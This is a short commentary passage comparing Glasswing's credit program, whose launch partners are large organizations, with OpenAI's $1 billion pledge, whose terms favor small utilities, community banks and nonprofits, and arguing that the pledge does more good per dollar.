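Marketing affects who benefits. A company looking for customers has reason to favor large organizations that can pay once the credits run out, and Glasswing's launch partners fit that description. The terms of OpenAI's $1 billion pledge favor small utilities, community banks and nonprofits, which would buy little at full price. If OpenAI follows those terms, then whatever its motives, its pledge will do more good per dollar than credits for Apple or Google.
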